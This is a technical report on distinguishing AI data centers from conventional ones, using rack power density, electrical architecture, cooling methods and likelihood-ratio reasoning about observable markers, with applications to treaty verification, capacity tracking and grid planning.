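# Telling AI data centers from conventional ones by rack power density, cooling and electrical design

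## How a data center is powered and cooled, and what a marker has to show

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The computers sit in upright cabinets called racks, which stand in rows in large rooms called data halls. Most halls hold general-purpose servers, storage and network equipment for websites, business software and cloud services. Since the early 2020s, operators have also been building halls for artificial intelligence (AI). These halls are full of accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

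AI and conventional data centers both turn electricity into heat and move the heat outdoors, using largely the same types of equipment. The big physical difference is rack power density, the electrical power that the equipment in one rack draws. A rack of recent AI hardware draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW), while racks elsewhere commonly draw about 10 kW, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI infrastructure. Rack power density accounts for most of the differences that an outsider can look for.

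### From the substation to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data center at high voltage through a substation, a yard of transformers, switches and protective gear on or beside the site. The transformers lower the supply to medium voltage, usually between 12 and 35 kilovolts. Switchgear, banks of switches and circuit breakers, then splits the supply among cables to different parts of the campus.

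From here on, Challa, Zhou and Jhala (2026) model the plant as a row of identical blocks in *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers*. Each block feeds a fixed share of the site's IT power (the power that computing equipment uses, without cooling, lighting or conversion losses) plus the associated cooling. Inside a block, a second transformer lowers the voltage again, to 415 or 480 volts in the example in *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026). The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of converters with batteries that carries the load through a dip or short interruption. If the outage lasts, a standby generator starts, usually a diesel, and an automatic transfer switch moves the load onto it. After the UPS comes either a power distribution unit (PDU), which divides the supply into circuits for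 the racks, or a busway, a rail of enclosed conductors that racks tap into. Power supplies in the rack convert the alternating current to direct current at about 48 volts, and regulators next to the chips lower it to roughly 1 volt. Some designs move the batteries into the racks and drop the central UPS, which saves about a tenth of the energy the power delivery system consumes, according to *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026).

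Challa and colleagues calculate that a site with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power, built in blocks of 2.5 MW, needs 40 blocks in seven halls, with 40 transformers, 40 generators, 160 UPS modules and 480 PDUs. Upstream of these are four large transformers, although three could carry the load. The fourth provides redundancy, which is spare equipment that takes over when something fails. Engineers write N for no spare, N+1 for one spare unit and 2N for a full duplicate. One duplicated component is weak evidence that the whole path from substation to rack is redundant, because the path is only as redundant as its least redundant part.

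The inputs to this calculation are the IT power, the block size, an efficiency ratio and the class of site, which can be colocation (a landlord renting space to many customers), hyperscale (a large cloud company's own facility) or AI. The class only sets default values for block size and efficiency, so a hyperscale site and an AI site of equal power can end up with the same list of transformers and generators.

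### From the chip to the outdoor air

One kilowatt of electricity into computing equipment produces approximately one kilowatt of heat (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025, *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*). Chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy, so the electricity that switches their transistors becomes heat in the silicon. The signals that leave the building carry away almost none of that energy. Equipment along the power path adds its own losses. *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024) gives an efficiency of 95% for modern uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs). At that efficiency, a UPS feeding 10 MW of servers gives off about half a megawatt of heat.

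A data center's cooling plant has to match its power, whatever the computers are doing. Ten megawatts of payroll servers give off as much heat as ten megawatts of accelerators. The amount of cooling equipment is therefore a good gauge of power, but it can't by itself show what kind of chip is inside.

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) traces the heat through three loops, and someone walking through a building can follow the same order.

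The first loop takes heat out of the rack. In an air-cooled hall, server fans blow room air across the hot components. A computer room air handler (CRAH), in effect a large radiator with fans and cold water inside, then cools that air and returns it. Newer halls often use fan walls, which are bigger units along one side of the room. Small or old halls often use computer room air conditioners (CRACs), which contain their own refrigeration circuit. A rear-door heat exchanger is a water-cooled radiator on the back of a rack that cools the air as it leaves.

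In direct-to-chip liquid cooling, liquid flows through metal plates fixed to the chips. A coolant distribution unit (CDU), made up of a pump and heat exchanger, keeps the liquid in the racks separate from the building's water. The plates usually don't cover every component, so some heat, called residual air heat, still enters the room air, and most liquid-cooled halls keep some air handlers to remove it. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus (2026)*, on building simulation software, divides a liquid-cooled processor's heat between coolant and room air, whereas all the heat from an air-cooled machine goes into the room. Immersion cooling, which submerges whole servers in a non-conducting fluid, avoids air cooling but is less common.

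The second loop is the building's water circuit. It picks up heat at the air handlers or CDUs and, at many sites, carries it to a chiller. A chiller cools water with a compressor, as a refrigerator does, and can bring it below the outdoor temperature.

The third loop releases the heat outdoors. A cooling tower evaporates water to do this. A dry cooler is an outdoor radiator with fans and no compressor. It uses no water but cannot cool below the outdoor temperature. An air-cooled chiller combines the compressor and the outdoor radiator in one unit, on the roof or on a pad beside the building.

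The choice among these machines depends heavily on the supply temperature, which is the temperature of the liquid or air when it reaches the equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a traditional hall that cools water to 7°C to give its servers air at 22°C, which takes a chiller in most climates. Masanet, by contrast, describes a liquid-cooled rack that accepts coolant at 45°C. With a 5°C margin for the heat exchanger, a dry cooler can cool that rack until the outdoor air passes 40°C. Some buildings have no second or third loop. Microsoft and Meta have long run halls that draw in filtered outside air, pass it through the servers and blow it out again.

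Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as total facility power divided by IT power. At a PUE of 1.5, a site with 10 MW of IT power draws 15 MW, and by the rule of thumb in *Datacenter Anatomy*, about 3 to 4 MW of the extra 5 MW goes to cooling. PUE appears in many planning documents, but it is a poor indicator of what a hall contains. Google and Meta had already reached about 1.1 with largely conventional fleets. Server fans also count as IT power, so a liquid-cooled hall without them can have a worse PUE than an air-cooled one while using less electricity.

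### Who needs to know

AI rules that depend on counting chips are the most demanding case. Under the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), national authorities would compare operators' declared computing clusters with chip makers' sales records, and satellite and aerial images would provide an outside check. Sales records identify a chip's owner more readily than its location. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that public research had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. An inspector arriving at an undeclared hall has to judge whether it could contain some of the remaining chips.

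Researchers who track data center construction classify sites from a distance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it combines satellite images, permits and company statements. Its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. A wrong classification makes the researchers' totals less accurate, but an error is more serious for a treaty inspector, because a single missed hall may be the violation.

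Grid planners also need to tell AI data centers from conventional ones, because they will study the wrong behavior if they mistake a training site for an ordinary cloud site. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) points out that accelerators can change their power draw quickly and all together, and ESIG's slides for grid engineers, *Large Data Center Load Study Considerations* (2025), list variable power as the key feature of AI training. Other hazards come with any large data center. Henry recounts in *Large Load Risk* that on July 22, 2026, after a transmission line fault, many data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power and took roughly 3,000 MW off the grid. NERC (2026), the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, accordingly groups AI training, cryptocurrency mining and traditional data centers as "computational load", and found that grid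 companies generally lacked adequate methods for handling it.

### Three questions that run together

"Is that an AI data center?" bundles three questions, and they call for different evidence.

Epoch AI looks for cooling units outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators and a substation, which it presents as the distinguishing features of modern AI data centers. These features distinguish data centers from warehouses and factories, but a large cloud facility full of ordinary servers can have all three.

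Cooling equipment indicates how much power a data center can use, because the electricity becomes heat that the equipment must remove. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the visible cooling equipment and divides by a factor for the heat of power supplies and lighting to get the IT power. Permits for generators and substations also indicate capacity. Neither method shows what the power is used for. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a steady draw of 10 MW fits smelters, paper mills and large hospital campuses as well as data centers, and they cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW.

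Epoch AI usually judges from outside the building whether a data center's power is for accelerators. Unless a company has disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers them from who owns the hardware and what that owner was buying in the previous quarter. It labels each chip type in its database as a disclosure or an estimate. This distinction matters because the headline figures for computing capacity depend on the chip type. Analysts express that capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. For OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI lists 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or 0.8 kW for each. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kW, the figure for the H100 generation itself. Both conversions assume that the power feeds accelerators. If it feeds web servers, a sound power estimate can still produce a worthless computing estimate.

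A legal definition can also combine the question of how much power a data center uses with the question of what it uses the power for. A July 2025 White House order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, defines a qualifying project as one with more than 100 MW of new load "dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". A substation permit can prove the size of the load, but other evidence is needed to show that the load is dedicated to those uses.

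How a data center is used is a further question beyond these three. Power and cooling design is evidence of the hardware a hall can support, but only weak evidence of whether its accelerators are training a new model, answering users or standing idle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the step from locating a data center to determining how it is used a "large leap".

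### What counts as an AI hall

A data hall can contain a mix of AI and conventional equipment. A cloud company may put a few rows of GPU servers in a room of ordinary ones, and every AI cluster needs some ordinary servers, storage and switches. In this report, an AI hall is a data hall whose IT power goes mostly to AI accelerators, and a conventional hall is one that mainly runs general-purpose servers, storage and networking. These definitions apply to halls rather than buildings because a single building can contain both kinds.

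Whether a data center is "mostly" AI depends on which equipment is counted. Epoch AI's overhead factors, taken from an Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs, imply that even in a pure AI cluster the accelerator chips use only about 57% of the IT power. Processors, memory, fans and network equipment use the rest. It makes more sense to count the whole server built around the accelerators than the chips alone. If AI servers use 60% of a hall's power, the hall qualifies when whole servers are counted, but not when only the chips are, because they use about 39%. Near the halfway line, an estimated share ("probably between 40% and 70%") is more useful than a yes or no.

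The definition is also based on hardware, regardless of purpose. It includes a supercomputer made of GPUs even if it mostly runs weather forecasts, but excludes one made of general-purpose processors, even if it is dense and liquid-cooled.

### What makes a marker good

A marker is an observable feature that serves as evidence that a hall is an AI hall, such as pipes to every rack or an unusually heavy busway. A false positive is a conventional or other non-AI facility that shows the marker. Supercomputing centers are the classic source of false positives for density-related markers, since Van Geet and Sickinger put their racks at 60 kW as early as 2013. A false negative is an AI hall that lacks the marker. For example, Amazon's standard data center building has no obvious cooling fans outside, but according to Epoch AI it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators.

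The likelihood ratio puts both failures into one number. It is how many times more often the marker appears in AI halls than in other halls:

likelihood ratio = (share of AI halls with the marker) / (share of other halls with the marker)

The numerator is one minus the false negative rate, and the denominator is the false positive rate. A marker with a ratio of 1 is useless, however striking it looks. Backup generators show why the three questions have to be kept separate. Nearly all large data centers have them and few warehouses have rows of them, so the ratio is high for the first question, but it is close to 1 for telling AI halls from conventional halls.

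A ratio also applies only to the population it was measured in. Koopmanschap and Barten examine a satellite-image classifier for data centers that found every facility above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Its false negative rate was therefore 0% above 10 MW and 100% below, though with so few cases neither figure is precise. The ratio for a marker of AI halls will likewise differ depending on whether the "other halls" in the denominator are office server rooms, cloud halls or supercomputers.

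To use the ratio, one starts from the odds before seeing the marker, the prior odds, and multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A water-cooled rack is more likely to be used for AI in a hall that an AI company has just leased than in the basement of a university physics department, because AI use was more likely there to begin with. The same reasoning applies to forecasting rain. Suppose dark morning clouds are six times as common on rainy days as on dry ones. Where it rains one day in four (odds of 1 to 3), a dark morning raises the odds of rain to 2 to 1. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, the same clouds still leave a dry day far more likely.

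## Working out rack density and what hardware it implies

Building documents rarely state how much power a rack draws. A permit may give the size of the electrical supply, a floor plan may show racks as rows of rectangles, and a lease may give kilowatts per square meter. An analyst can estimate rack power density from any of these, but each method has its own errors, some large enough to make a conventional hall look like an AI hall.

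### Getting density from documents

If the documents give both the IT power and the number of racks, one division is enough:

average rack density = IT power / number of racks

Many permits cover the whole facility, so overhead must be subtracted before calculating power per rack. A building with a 15 MW supply and a PUE of 1.5 has about 10 MW for its computers, or 25 kW for each of 400 racks. Ignoring the PUE would give 37.5 kW. Counting duplicate supplies can cause a bigger error, because two 15 MW feeds that back each other up still support only 15 MW.

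The rack count usually comes from a floor plan, where some positions may be empty on purpose. NVIDIA's (2023) data center guide for the DGX H100, a server with eight H100 GPUs, describes a block of racks that produces 358 kW of heat in an area where the cooling can remove only 260 kW. Leaving an empty position between server racks raises the available cooling to 460 kW. Counting every position as a rack would then give roughly half the true density.

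Racks also differ in size. The rack for Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, is wider than a typical one, according to Makhija (2025), in *TPU Rack Overview*. The market research firm ABI Research describes the format of Helios, AMD's new AI rack, as nearly twice the size of NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack. Size matters most when the only figure is power per square meter:

rack density = power per square meter × floor area per rack

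The floor area per rack includes a share of the aisles. NVIDIA's H100 guide recommends racks 0.8 m wide and 1.2 m deep, with at least 1.2 m for the aisle in front and 0.9 m for the aisle behind. Each rack shares both aisles with the row opposite, so it takes up 0.8 × (1.2 + 0.6 + 0.45) = 1.8 square meters. Walkways, columns and indoor cooling units add to this, and 2.5 to 3 square meters per rack is a reasonable working assumption. A hall at 2 kW per square meter then has racks of 5 to 6 kW, while a hall full of 130 kW racks would have 43 to 52 kW per square meter. Using the area of the whole building, including offices and electrical rooms, understates the density. Double-size racks also make it look too low, since a Helios rack at about 245 kW has the same power per square meter as a standard rack at a little over 120 kW.

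Circuit ratings come closest to the individual rack. For a three-phase circuit, the usual kind in a data center:

usable power = √3 × voltage × current × power factor × derating

The power factor is the share of volts times amps that does useful work, and NVIDIA assumes 0.95. Derating is the share of the breaker's rating that local rules allow for continuous use, either 80% or 100% in NVIDIA's examples. A 415-volt, 32-amp circuit at 100% therefore carries 21.8 kW. Four DGX H100 servers draw 40.8 kW and need two such circuits, but NVIDIA specifies three so that one can fail. Adding up all three would give 65 kW, although the rack can never draw more than 44 kW. The multiplication is worth redoing even where a table supplies the answer, because NVIDIA's guide lists 32.8 kW for a 208-volt, 60-amp circuit at 80%, while the formula gives 16.4 kW.

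Ratings printed on power supplies overstate power draw by more. NVIDIA's DGX B300, a more recent eight-GPU server, draws 14.5 kW but has twelve 3.2 kW supplies, which total 38 kW. Lenovo sells NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack, which has a design power of 135 kW, with six or eight 33 kW power shelves, for a total of 198 or 264 kW. A purchase order for power shelves is good evidence of a dense rack, but the shelves' combined rating can make the hardware seem a full generation newer than it is.

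### What an average conceals

The building with 10 MW and 400 racks averages 25 kW per rack, but different mixes of racks can produce that average. All 400 racks might draw 25 kW each, or 60 might draw 135 kW each while the other 340, full of storage, switches and ordinary servers, draw under 6 kW each. In the second case, the hall is an AI hall because AI racks use 81% of the power.

An average does limit how many dense racks there can be. If ordinary racks draw at least *p* and dense racks draw *d*:

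maximum number of dense racks = (IT power − number of racks × *p*) / (*d* − *p*)

With *p* at 5 kW and *d* at 135 kW, the 10 MW building can hold at most 61 dense racks. This limit depends strongly on *p*. If the ordinary racks in a 400-rack hall averaging 8 kW draw 5 kW each, the hall can hold nine dense racks, which use 38% of the power. If they draw 3 kW, it can hold 15, which use 63%, so an average as low as 8 kW doesn't prove that a hall is conventional. A high average is more informative, because at least one rack must draw as much as the average.

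Supporting racks lower an AI cluster's average rack density by varying amounts. NVIDIA's H100 guide puts 32 servers in eight racks of 40.8 kW and adds two management racks, for which its cooling example assumes 20 kW each. The average across all ten racks is still 37 kW. Newer layouts have more supporting racks. Google's Ironwood pod has 144 racks of TPUs plus separate racks for optical switches and for CDUs. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin pod has 40 racks and 1,152 GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi. At 72 GPUs to a rack, the GPUs fill only 16 racks, and the rest hold CPUs, storage, network switches and specialized inference chips.

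Dividing a site's total power by its number of GPU racks can overestimate or underestimate the power of each rack. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has a design power of 227 kW at its highest setting. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* offers 1,152 GPUs in a 5 MW package, which works out to 312 kW per GPU rack because the 5 MW also has to cover equipment outside those racks. NVIDIA advertises 40,000 of these GPUs in a 100 MW site, or 180 kW per rack, because it assumes power-management software that lets more racks share a supply than could all run at full power.

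### Design density and installed density

A hall's design density is the most power per rack that its electrical and cooling systems can support. Its installed density depends on the equipment in place. The two can differ widely. For example, a landlord may provide 30 kW to every rack position and rent the hall to a bank whose racks draw 8 kW each.

Two drawings of the same AI hall can imply different rack densities and both be correct, because parts of the hall may be sized for different GPU power settings. In its planning guide for sites with a fixed power supply, NVIDIA advises operators to size the wiring and cooling at the racks for MaxP, the highest power setting, and the building's main water loop for MaxQ, a lower limit that gives the most computation per watt. NVIDIA also advises building every planned rack position at the start but filling only as many as the first workload needs,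 so a new AI hall may look underused for months.

A meter reading can also differ from thermal design power, the figure in most specifications. NVIDIA defines that figure as a level for planning and explicitly not as a prediction of what a workload will draw. For the DGX H100, the reading should be close to the design figure, since NVIDIA expects those servers to run at or near their peak continuously on AI work. Newer racks smooth their demand. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip-engineering conference, reports a 13% cut in peak power during training. Google's Ironwood racks have one power limit for periods longer than a second and a higher one for bursts of about 100 milliseconds, which a slow meter would miss.

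Design density limits what a hall could hold without a refit. A measured load shows only the minimum installed, since equipment may be idle or running below its limit. An analyst who has only one of these figures should say which.

### Why air runs out

Air cools a rack by warming up as it passes through, and the airflow needed follows from the conservation of energy:

airflow = power / (air density × specific heat × temperature rise)

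Air near sea level has a density of about 1.2 kg per cubic meter, and warming one kilogram of it by 1 °C takes about 1.005 kJ, its specific heat. Air typically warms by 12 °C as it passes through a server, so each cubic meter carries off 1.2 × 1.005 × 12 = 14.5 kJ. A 10 kW rack therefore needs about 0.7 cubic meters of air per second, and a 130 kW rack needs about 9.

Lenovo's GB300 rack is 0.6 m wide and 2.3 m high, so its front has an area of about 1.4 square meters. The nine cubic meters of air per second needed for 130 kW would cross that front at 6.5 m/s, a steady breeze, and move much faster through the gaps between components. For a 10 kW rack, the speed would be 0.5 m/s. Twenty 130 kW racks facing one aisle would need 180 cubic meters of cold air every second.

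The formula doesn't set a fixed limit, because the temperature rise is a design choice. NVIDIA asks for 157 cubic feet per minute for each kilowatt of H100 equipment, which means a rise of about 11 K. For the DGX B300, it lists 1,500 cubic feet per minute at 70% fan speed, which means a rise of 17 K at 14.5 kW. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* puts four B300 servers in a standard rack at about 56 kW. By these figures, the 56 kW rack needs slightly less air than the older 41 kW rack, 2.8 cubic meters per second compared with 3.0.

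Designers can't increase the temperature rise indefinitely, though. NVIDIA warns that cables need a lower rating or a different route once the air behind the racks passes 60°C. With air entering at 27°C, the top of the recommended range, that allows a rise of 33 K. Cooling 130 kW would then take only 3.3 cubic meters of air per second, slightly more than an H100 rack already moves. Cooling the chip is harder, because it can shed heat only into much cooler air and needs a large metal heat sink, which takes up height. The DGX H100 fits eight GPUs into eight rack units (a unit is 44 mm), and the hotter B300 version needs ten. The liquid-cooled GB300 rack fits four GPUs into a tray one unit high. Four air-cooled B300 servers fill 40 units of a rack that typically has about 48, which leaves too little room for a fifth.

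In a given server, fan power also rises with roughly the cube of the airflow, so moving twice the air takes about eight times the power. Google adopted liquid cooling early for reasons like these. According to Hot Chips slides on its liquid cooling (2025), the liquid-cooled TPU v3 allowed twice the chip density of the air-cooled TPU v2. The cooling pumps used less than 5% of the power that fans would have needed for chips that hot.

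The practical limit of air cooling depends on the room. Thin air carries less heat, and NVIDIA lowers the maximum inlet temperature for the DGX H100 from 30°C near sea level to 20°C above about 1,500 m. Leaks between hot and cold aisles waste some of the airflow, and a hall with few racks can supply more air to each. Published thresholds therefore vary. *Tying it all together* (Buss and Sathish, 2026), a slide deck from the market research firm IDC, places plain air cooling below about 15 kW per rack. NVIDIA advised against more than four H100 servers per rack, about 41 kW, and later published the 56 kW design. IDC's figure suits an ordinary room, while NVIDIA's suit a room prepared for dense racks. Between 15 and about 60 kW, density alone doesn't show whether a rack uses air or liquid cooling. Above 100 kW, liquid cooling is close to certain.

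Water can remove the same heat with a much smaller flow. A liter absorbs about 4.18 kJ per kelvin, so with a 10 K rise it carries away nearly 42 kJ, and removing 130 kW takes about 3 liters per second. Water holds roughly 3,500 times as much heat as air per unit of volume and degree (StorageReview rounds this up to 4,000).

Makers' specifications agree with the calculation. Lenovo requires 177 liters per minute (2.95 liters per second) for a GB300 rack when the coolant arrives at 45°C, and 59 liters per minute when it arrives at 25°C. In both cases, if the liquid takes 90% of the rack's 135 kW, it leaves at about 55°C. Colder coolant can warm by more before it leaves, so the rack needs less of it. A density estimate based on the flow rate in a piping drawing can therefore be wrong by a factor of three unless the drawing also gives the temperatures. For AMD's Helios, the hardware news site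 ServeTheHome reports 385 liters per minute to remove up to 245 kW, which implies that the coolant warms by about 9 K.

### Rack power by hardware generation

Until 2024, most AI hardware came as separate servers that fitted into ordinary racks, and the customer decided how many to put in each. The DGX H100 guide gives layouts with one, two and four servers per rack. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is instead a complete rack, with 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays and nine trays of switches that connect them, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware*. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) lists the rack's power as about 120 to 140 kW. For its successor, the GB300 NVL72, Lenovo gives a design power of 135 kW and a peak of up to 155 kW.

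NVIDIA's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production. Many articles put it at 190 to 230 kW depending on the power setting, but Spheron, a GPU cloud company, traced both ends of that range to a single analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo, so their agreement adds little evidence. The upper end is solid because NVIDIA has since given 227 kW as the MaxP design power, and Supermicro sizes its cooling for the same figure. The lower end still rests mainly on Kuo, though it is plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* says each GPU's rating rose from 1.8 to 2.3 kW. At the earlier rating, the rack's 72 GPUs would draw 36 kW less, reducing the total from 227 to 191 kW.

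The same GPU also comes in a smaller server, the HGX Rubin NVL8, which holds eight GPUs and draws about 24 kW, according to 2CRSi. Supermicro fits up to nine of these servers in a rack, which together draw about 216 kW. No version of Rubin uses air cooling.

AMD launched the 72-GPU Helios, its first direct competitor to these racks (AMD, 2026). Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* reports that it is in production, with deployments starting in the second half of 2026. ABI Research describes a reference design by AMD and the electrical company Schneider for 246 kW racks, close to ServeTheHome's figure of 245 kW.

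| System | Generation | Accelerators per rack | Rack power | Cooling | Power figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100, one, two or four servers | 2022 | 8, 16 or 32 | 10.2, 20.4 or 40.8 kW | Air | NVIDIA |
| GB200 NVL72 | 2024 | 72 | about 120–140 kW | Mostly liquid | Ali and colleagues |
| DGX B300, four servers | 2025 | 32 | about 56 kW | Air | NVIDIA |
| GB300 NVL72 | 2025 | 72 | 135 kW, peak 155 kW | Mostly liquid | Lenovo |
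| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | 72 | 227 kW at MaxP, about 190 kW at a lower setting | Liquid | NVIDIA; Spheron |
| HGX Rubin NVL8, nine servers | 2026 | 72 | about 216 kW | Liquid | 2CRSi, multiplied by nine |
| AMD Helios | 2026 | 72 | up to 245 kW | Liquid | ServeTheHome |
| NVIDIA Kyber | Planned, 2027 or later | | about 600 kW | Liquid | 2CRSi |

Google and Amazon design racks for their own use and tend to advertise chips rather than kilowatts. Google's Ironwood rack holds 64 TPUs and can exceed 100 kW when full, according to Mujtaba's report of a Google talk. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that its successor for training, the TPU 8t, spreads 9,600 chips over 300 racks, or 32 per rack. That is half as many as Ironwood, so a newer generation doesn't always mean more chips in a rack. But a coming inference model, the TPU 8i Max,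 puts twice the silicon of the TPU 8i into the same rack footprint, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*.

The same chip can be installed at different rack densities. For Amazon's Trainium3, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes an air-cooled rack design, the NL32x2, and a liquid-cooled one, the NL72x2. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells systems of up to 144 chips and says that the new racks hold more than twice as many chips as the Trainium2 racks. Similarly, a rack of four air-cooled servers holds 32 of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs, while a liquid-cooled system from Supermicro holds up to 144. Those 144 GPUs alone could draw 158 kW.

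The 600 kW racks are still plans, and sources disagree about which product they belong to. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks* and 2CRSi both link the figure to NVIDIA's Kyber rack, which 2CRSi expects in 2027. Buss and Sathish link it to Feynman, a later GPU generation, and chart it for 2028. Google plans 1 MW racks. A 2026 building document that mentions 600 kW per rack is evidence of what the owner hopes to install later.

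### What each density band allows and excludes

Rack density is more reliable for ruling out hardware than for identifying it. The bands below give the load of a single fully equipped rack and are based on American systems, so a hall built for Huawei's accelerators might not match them.

A rack of up to about 10 kW most likely holds ordinary servers, storage or switches. It can't be a 72-GPU rack in operation, and even one HGX Rubin server would need more power than that. One DGX H100 needs 10.2 kW, and NVIDIA publishes a layout with one per rack for rooms with weak cooling, so a hall of 10 kW racks could still be an AI hall of the H100 generation.

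The range from 15 to 60 kW is the most ambiguous. It includes racks with two or four H100 servers, racks with up to four B300 servers, and the 23 to 25 kW liquid-cooled chassis that holds Cerebras's wafer-sized AI chip. It also includes the supercomputer racks that Van Geet and Sickinger described. A complete NVL72 rack under load falls outside this range. The pattern of power values can help identify the hardware. A circuit schedule in which racks repeat at 10.2, 20.4 and 40.8 kW closely matches DGX H100 servers, and steps of 14.5 kW match the B300. Mixed general-purpose equipment would be unlikely to produce such regular steps.

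Few standard AI racks fall between 60 and 100 kW. A load in this range could come from three or four HGX Rubin servers, a larger rack running below its limit, or a supercomputer.

At 100 to 160 kW per rack, the most likely candidates are the GB200, the GB300 and Google's Ironwood, and cooling by air alone is effectively ruled out. Dates can narrow the choice. If the plans for a hall with 130 kW racks date from 2021, three years before the GB200, a supercomputer is more likely. A rack measured at 130 kW could also be a Vera Rubin running a light workload, but a sustained measurement well above 155 kW rules out a GB300 NVL72.

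A rack that draws 190 to 250 kW could be a Vera Rubin or Helios rack. It could also be Supermicro's 144-GPU B300 rack, whose load reaches this range once its processors, memory and network cards are counted along with its GPUs. An analyst should check whether a reported figure is the load or the capacity of the power shelves before concluding that a hall has 2026 hardware, because a GB300 rack with eight shelves has 264 kW of capacity. Figures above 250 kW need the same check. 2CRSi lists four 110 kW shelves for a Vera Rubin rack, so a figure of 440 kW can describe a rack that draws about half that.

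Assuming the wrong GPU generation distorts any estimate of the number of chips. An H100 server draws about 1.3 kW per GPU, and a Vera Rubin rack at MaxP draws about 3.2 kW per GPU. Fully loaded racks drawing ten megawatts could therefore hold about 7,800 H100s or 3,200 Rubin GPUs. The Rubin GPUs would provide more computing, because NVIDIA rates each at about four times the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. That makes 3,200 of them equivalent to nearly 13,000 H100s.

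## Identifying how the racks are cooled

A rack's cooling is often easier to observe than its power, since pipes and air handlers are visible. It also provides a check on density figures from documents, because a rack can't run for long at more power than its cooling can remove as heat. The arrangements below are listed roughly from lowest capacity to highest. Their ranges overlap, so a 35 kW rack could use any of several.

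### Cooling the air

In the simplest halls, computer room air conditioners (CRACs) or air handlers (CRAHs) stand against the walls and blow cold air into the room, often through a raised floor with perforated tiles. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say a CRAC can provide up to 100 kW of cooling, so a 2 MW hall needs at least 20. In an open room, hot exhaust mixes with the cold supply, which is largely why older halls need water at 7°C to deliver air at 22°C. Open rooms suit racks of up to 5 or 10 kW, the usual density in the 2010s.

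Panels and doors around either the hot aisles or the cold ones keep hot and cold air from mixing. In most new halls, the hot air returns through a space above the ceiling to fan walls of 500 to 600 kW each. This arrangement can easily cool the 15 to 20 kW racks typical of modern cloud halls. *Integrated Design Principles*, guidance from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, puts the practical limit of air cooling at about 40 kW per rack, up from earlier estimates of 25 to 35 kW. NVIDIA's layout for B300 servers exceeds that limit, at 56 kW per rack.

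A wide hot aisle can reveal dense air-cooled racks on a floor plan that gives no power figures. In Schneider Electric's *3818 kW, Tier III, NAM, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled & Air-Cooled AI Clusters*, a template for builders, 12 kW racks share hot aisles 1.2 m wide. The 40 kW AI racks in the same room share a hot aisle 2.4 m wide because they push out far more air.

In-row coolers are narrow air handlers that stand between the racks. They draw in hot air at the back of the row and return cool air at the front, so the air travels a meter or two instead of crossing the room. They commonly serve racks of about 10 to 30 kW. On a plan they appear as slim rectangles at regular intervals, each with a supply and a return pipe. A CDU can occupy the same position, but it can be identified by its higher capacity. An in-row air cooler removes tens of kilowatts, while the in-row CDU in GIGABYTE's *AI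 DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* has a capacity of 1,800 kW and 5-inch pipe connections.

A rear-door heat exchanger handles 30 to 40 kW per rack, or more than 50 kW with fans in the door. It cools the exhaust within centimeters of the servers, so it transfers about 80% of the theoretically possible heat, compared with 60 to 70% for a fan wall or CRAH, and can therefore use slightly warmer water. Rear doors are easy to mistake for direct-to-chip cooling on a piping drawing because both bring water to every rack. In the hall, you can tell them apart by the hoses, which run to a hinged radiator for a rear door and to pipes inside the rack for direct-to-chip cooling. Some racks have both, as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe at xAI's H100 and H200 cluster in Memphis.

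### Bringing liquid to the chips

In a direct-to-chip system, the coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps coolant to vertical pipes called manifolds, usually at the back of the rack, and hoses connect the manifolds to each server. Engineering drawings usually label the circuit between the CDU and the chips "TCS" (technology cooling system) and the building's water circuit "FWS" (facility water system). A TCS circuit on a drawing shows that the designer planned to send liquid to the racks, though the liquid may go to rear-door heat exchangers instead of the chips.

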